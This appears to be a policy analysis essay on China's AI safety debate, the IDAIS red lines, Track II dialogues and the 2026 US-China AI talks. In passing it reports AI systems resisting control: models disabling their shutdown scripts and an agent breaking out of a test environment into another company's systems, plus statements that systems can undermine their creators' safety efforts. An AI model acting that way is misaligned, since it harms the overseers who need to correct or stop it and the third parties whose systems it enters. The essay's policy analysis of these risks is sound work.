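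CnAISDA has little power to pursue that hope. It was a network of existing institutions, and in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and it could not impose requirements on Chinese developers. Fu said that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had given it. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

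BAAI is a member of CnAISDA and one of those that evaluate models. Its conference also hosted an early public discussion of the idea. Zhang Hongjiang is not among the builders whom Singer and colleagues profile, and he had stopped chairing BAAI almost a year before the conference. He deserves some credit for helping to build an institution where such a discussion could happen, but nothing connects him to CnAISDA's founding.

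Singer and colleagues make a good case that these experts brought about CnAISDA's creation. China had no domestic precedent for such a body, the founders are known, and the order of events fits. The researchers are more tentative about its effect on the leadership, writing only that Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session suggest that the group "may be influencing" leaders' thinking. Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese experts, which gives him an interest in finding that such contacts matter, but he and his co-authors still leave open whether CnAISDA can change domestic policy.

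### Safety as control of content

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project challenged the growing Western belief that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. He began with an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024, which Singer had read as a sign of consensus on preventing catastrophic risks. Colville compared the pledge with a set of standards that the CAC released three months later and that 10 of the 17 companies had helped produce.

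A model must pass the CAC's standards before it can legally launch in China. The standards require developers to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to update the bank at least once a month. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body involved in drafting the standards had helped write a set of sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power and some academic research or public art counts as a possible form of terrorism.

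Colville then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's suggested some and added official talking points. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process". A few prompts are not a systematic test, but the answers illustrate what the standards are for.

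Colville is right about binding rules, and Sheehan and Singer largely agree. They write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI regulation and that this is unlikely to change. Later legislation supports this view. China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

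His argument is weaker against the frameworks. Although a pledge about *anquan* can mean almost anything, a passage about AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power is plainly not about censorship. Sheehan and Singer also dispute the suspicion that such passages are meant for foreigners. They point out that the CAC released Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that the first framework had already led to Chinese standards. They quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who told Chinese readers that Framework 2.0 had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". China can have one safety policy that censors already enforce and another, on existential risk, that is still mostly plans.

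### The weight of the ministries

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), an essay for the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, focuses less on what the Chinese texts mean than on who has the power to act on them. Lee argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while China mainly weighs control against speed. In Lee's account, the Party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken its command over information, data and social order.

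Lee puts the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, on the side of control. The minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology. The state planning commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are on the side of speed, and are carrying out a plan to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

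Lee also finds a small frontier-risk community of the science ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, with "far less institutional authority" than these bodies. Companies worry more about breaking rules on political content, which can immediately threaten their business, than about distant catastrophes. Public military doctrine shows little sign of support for restraint.

This persuasively explains why warnings might be heard and still change little. It also fits Zhang's position, since his contacts were mostly in science and business. But the essay acknowledges a large exception to Lee's division. The CAC, one of the most powerful agencies on the control side, supervises the standards body behind the safety frameworks, and so has sponsored the official warnings about loss of control. The small frontier-risk community has therefore had help from outside.

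In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters concluded that the authorities see advanced AI escaping human oversight as a risk serious enough to plan for. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside ordinary problems such as data poisoning, so they are mainly about products already in use. Still, being able to interrupt an agent helps against both loss of control and ordinary failures.

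Confidence in state power may reduce the sense of urgency. In a *New York Times* report republished by The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. TC260 has itself cited models that disabled their shutdown scripts, which is a reason to doubt that it would be so easy.

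### A medium-to-low priority

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says that a report from a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. This ranking comes from within the state system and appeared after two national frameworks had discussed loss of control, so it is probably the best single piece of evidence that official language overstates how concerned officials are.

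The report is probably the 2025 survey of AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Jeffrey Ding translated part of it in issue 343 of his ChinAI newsletter, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The subject, type of institution and approximate date all match. CAICT also tests models, and Concordia AI says the think tank in question had just released evaluations of coding models. But Ding does not mention the ranking in his commentary, so the match is not certain.

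Ding noted that the four authors had ties to CAICT, the industry and police ministries, and an industry alliance, and that they cited a German cybersecurity centre and Stanford's AI Index. They listed "value alignment lapses", meaning failures to keep a model's values in line with human ones, among the unknown risks of more capable models. Ding also noticed that CAICT's own safety tests had narrowed. In April 2024 they covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

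CAICT has since reversed that trend. In February 2026 it released a second version of its benchmark, which added a category for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The reason for the low ranking has also become harder to defend, because TC260 wrote seven months later that recursive self-improvement was already visible. Neither change shows that officials now rank loss of control above jobs, growth or political stability.

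## What red lines and unofficial dialogues achieved between China and the West, 2024–2026

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on what AI systems must never do, but left most enforcement details for later. Over the next two years they worked out how governments might check compliance. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments restarted their own talks.

### The Venice and Shanghai statements

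IDAIS held its third meeting in Venice in September 2024. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue Lan, spent three days discussing ways to enforce the Beijing red lines.

Gardels reprinted their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. These kept the earlier demands for registration, market penalties and a third of research spending, and added a procedure in which governments and scientists would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model's design is unlikely to cause harm. Governments could forbid further training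 or release until independent experts approved the case. Monitoring would continue after release, and an international body would bring national safety authorities together and eventually audit their rules.

Gardels considered this the group's most substantive consensus so far. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so he had some reason to be generous. But the Venice text is more usable than the Beijing one, and a regulator could start from it.

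He also compared IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and, in his account, influenced several arms control treaties. Pugwash first met in 1957, six years before governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the lack of a treaty three years after the Oxford meeting is weak evidence that IDAIS has failed. But governments may have less time to act if AI advances as fast as the signatories expect.

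The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The signatories asked developers for safety assurances and called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour and more research on AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that much of it echoed earlier ones. The main change was that the Shanghai group wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas earlier signatories had described the dangers as largely in the future.

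The Shanghai visit also gave scientists access to officials. Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member, and Hinton separately met a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official summaries do not specify the risks discussed.

Gardels does not name Zhang Hongjiang among those at Venice, and Concordia AI does not name him among the Shanghai signatories. Both name only some of the people involved, so he may have taken part in either.

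### Who adopted a red line

No government appears to have turned any of the five Beijing red lines into a binding ban. In September 2025, eighteen months after the Beijing meeting, the Global Call for AI Red Lines was still asking governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines".

The Shanghai AI Lab came closest to adopting the Beijing red lines. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and strategic deception. The lab and its collaborators then tested 18 leading models against these red lines and indicators. Four of the five Beijing lines have a close counterpart in the framework, but the fifth, power-seeking, has no heading of its own.

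Some of this may have come from IDAIS, since researchers from the lab signed the Shanghai statement. But the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The framework is also only a guideline that developers can ignore.

Chinese companies promised less. Seventeen of them signed a voluntary safety pledge in December 2024, and five more joined in July 2025, when a new version came out. The pledge commits them to "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" but doesn't define those risks. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of how they keep the pledge "relatively generic".

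### Zhang's view in 2026

Zhang told Cheng in September 2026 that he fears AI has already crossed some of the red lines. That July, an OpenAI agent had broken out of a closed test environment and entered another company's systems. Cheng's text includes the word "probably", but the subheading above it does not.

It is hard to settle whether the agent crossed a red line, because the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on the undefined word "serious" and no institution has the authority to rule on a breach. Zhang said the incident mattered because nobody had designed the model to be malicious, not because of how much damage it did. He is right that an agent able to break into real systems is close to what the signatories feared.

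Zhang divided the risks of large models into misuse by bad people, malicious design, and unintended damage by a model given a harmless task. He found the last the most frightening, because such a model can plan its own behaviour without recognising the danger. He also said open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones. In March 2024 he had supported open-source models because they are easier to inspect. The two views are compatible, but his emphasis had moved from the benefits of openness to its dangers.

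Zhang accepted that if one country stops, another will catch up, but he called zero-sum thinking short-sighted. Yicai Global quotes him as saying that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". He said nobody can rely on countries and companies to restrain themselves because they are racing, so a cross-border system has to coordinate and supervise them.

He did not explain how such a system would work, and he gave two reasons it would be harder to run than nuclear controls. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, while an AI model is software. Nuclear research also belongs mostly to a few state institutions, while many companies build frontier models and compete for profit and market dominance.

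### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

Zhang's first point is strongest for a finished model, which someone can copy and run elsewhere while leaving little visible evidence. It is weaker for training, because the largest models need physical data centres full of specialised chips. Proposals for AI agreements therefore often focus on computing power. A government could declare its large training runs, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the chips and electricity in use.

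The Venice signatories wanted research on several such methods, including independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into the chips. The methods would have to let one state check another's claims without learning its secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, similarly asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that would not expose trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

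Better technology would not remove the political obstacle. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the coming talks for ChinaTalk in September 2026, expects China to resist the openness that arms control requires, because it may see such proposals as a way to contain its rise. He compares AI with China's nuclear build-up, where Beijing appears to want parity before it negotiates limits. Kimmel also cites a 2015 agreement against state-backed commercial hacking that depended on each side's "intent". Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. The Beijing ban on "unduly" seeking power has the same weakness, because it also depends on a judgment.

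### The case for unofficial dialogue

If binding agreements are out of reach, unofficial talks might still help make smaller ones possible. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, the former officials Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, made the case for it in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast from July 2026.

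Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other, so the dialogue rests on mutual interest. Both sides fear terrorists with AI-designed weapons and accidental wars. Outsiders can spend a hundred hours on a problem that officials have no time for, and governments can deny any connection with ideas they dislike. He said that Track II may bring better ideas, but did not claim that it has better access than official diplomacy. Hass added that progress is uneven, with sudden advances after meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

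The agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons would have been an obvious achievement to claim. Neither Hass nor Edelman mentioned it, even though Hass asked Edelman directly what he would tell people who are cynical about Track II. Other participants may have claimed credit elsewhere, and influence is hard to see when talks are deniable, because a government that borrows an idea need not acknowledge its source. Still, the omission counts against the claim that the dialogue produced the nuclear agreement.

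Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead credits the nuclear agreement to official talks in Geneva in May 2024. That account has problems too, because Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that it made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The origin of the agreement therefore remains uncertain.

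On the day the Oxford signatories released their statement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which describes the possible benefits and risks of such dialogues. Guest, Aird and Heide hoped that meetings would spread concern about AI safety and prepare for deeper cooperation. A published summary could also show each country that experts in the other were worried, which might weaken the excuse that the other country would not reciprocate safety measures.

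They saw three dangers in the dialogues. Talk of powerful AI might make participants keener to build it. Participants might lose influence at home if others saw them as dealing with an adversary or meddling in foreign policy. Participants might also pass on technical knowledge that speeds up the race. Zhang argued for larger models in March 2024, which shows how the first danger can arise, though there is no evidence that he got the idea from IDAIS.

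Guest and colleagues also thought Chinese participants would usually be closer to their government than American ones. They described BAAI as a "quasi-government organization" with arguably no American equivalent. Such ties would have made its chairman a valuable participant, but Zhang had left the post by the time he went to Oxford.

### What thirteen experts thought possible

Kimmel tried to measure how much official talks might achieve. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5. They gave each topic one score for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on it, and another for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

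Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent feasibility, both narrowly: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

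With only seven officials, one person raising a rating by two points moves the group's average by almost 0.3. One different respondent could easily have brought a topic that barely passed 50 per cent below that threshold. Kimmel recruited the officials from his own professional contacts and the other respondents through contacts and referrals, so nobody can calculate how well they represent a wider group. All seven officials were American, so their ratings do not indicate what Chinese officials would accept.

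The survey is more useful as a set of expert judgements than as a poll. Some of the experienced negotiators in it value these topics but doubt that governments will make progress on them. It also suggests that Track II participants may overestimate what officials can do with the results, although people who believe in dialogue are also more likely to attend. If Kimmel's former officials are right, the Beijing red lines on power-seeking and self-improvement were a poor place for governments to start.

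### The official talks of 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China announced an official dialogue on AI, ending what Concordia AI called a two-year freeze. Its initial aim was narrower than that of the unofficial dialogues. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

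About four months later, on 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting was awkward because Singer had warned against trading chips for safety promises, and such a trade is harder to avoid when the same negotiators are discussing tariffs.

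During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text had "AI", and promised another exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text had "in".

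The incident channel is the official idea most likely to have come out of Track II. On 12 May Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called for ways to communicate about AI incidents and technical exchanges on testing. The Venice signatories had also asked for incident reporting. By September the governments had agreed on a channel, and in November Bessent said he expected them to share best practices for testing. But hotlines are an old diplomatic tool, other experts had suggested similar measures, and neither government is known to have credited Xiao or the dialogue.

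The channel's value is also unproven. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Kimmel points out that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on an existing crisis line.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's vaguer account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer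 China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement. Beijing has not confirmed one, so Bessent's version remains an American account of what the leaders discussed.

By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a separate November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in the middle of the month. Nothing the governments had announced would stop either country from training or releasing a model.

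### Chinese reactions to pacing

Pacing, the 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, would restrain developers much more. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, argued for it in an essay that also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

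Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that this was mainly a response to what Amodei wrote about China. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that safety might require a slowdown, and no official Chinese statement followed. The contrast supports their reading, although Amodei's essay may just have been more prominent.

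Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable. In private conversations, some influential policy experts showed interest in pacing as one response to growing risks. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and Sheehan and Zhuang make clear that the wider community is not embracing the idea. The views Zhang gave in his interview fall somewhere in this range. He wanted more effort on testing and less on pushing models forward, but he didn't propose a pause, and he expected rivals to catch up with any country that stopped alone.

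### Why shared warnings have not produced cooperation

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) gives a different explanation for the gap between warnings and action, arguing that countries compete over the definition of AI risk. Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, which makes their companies essential to any solution. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong therefore prefers several competing governance systems, each learning from the others, over a single global agreement.

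The argument helps explain why Beijing read Amodei's essay as a plan for containment. But it divides the positions too neatly by country. Zhang and other Chinese scientists signed statements about existential risk, and Western scientists at Venice signed one that called AI safety a global public good. Zhang's explanation is simpler and does not depend on a dispute over definitions. Two countries can fully agree about a danger and still race, because each fears what will happen if it stops and the other continues.

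In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) tries to work within that rivalry. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Official and unofficial talks would let them exchange warnings and testing methods. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Officials could learn whether the other side understood a risk and had worked on it, without having to trust its promises.

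Sheehan's approach requires much less of governments than the Beijing statement did, and is closer to what they agreed to in 2026. It also depends on the self-restraint that Zhang considers unreliable. National self-interest may lead a government to test AI models for bioweapons risks, which threaten its own population, but is less likely to make it delay a model that could put it ahead. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, but he thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Zhang wants cross-border supervision but has not said who could impose it on Washington and Beijing.
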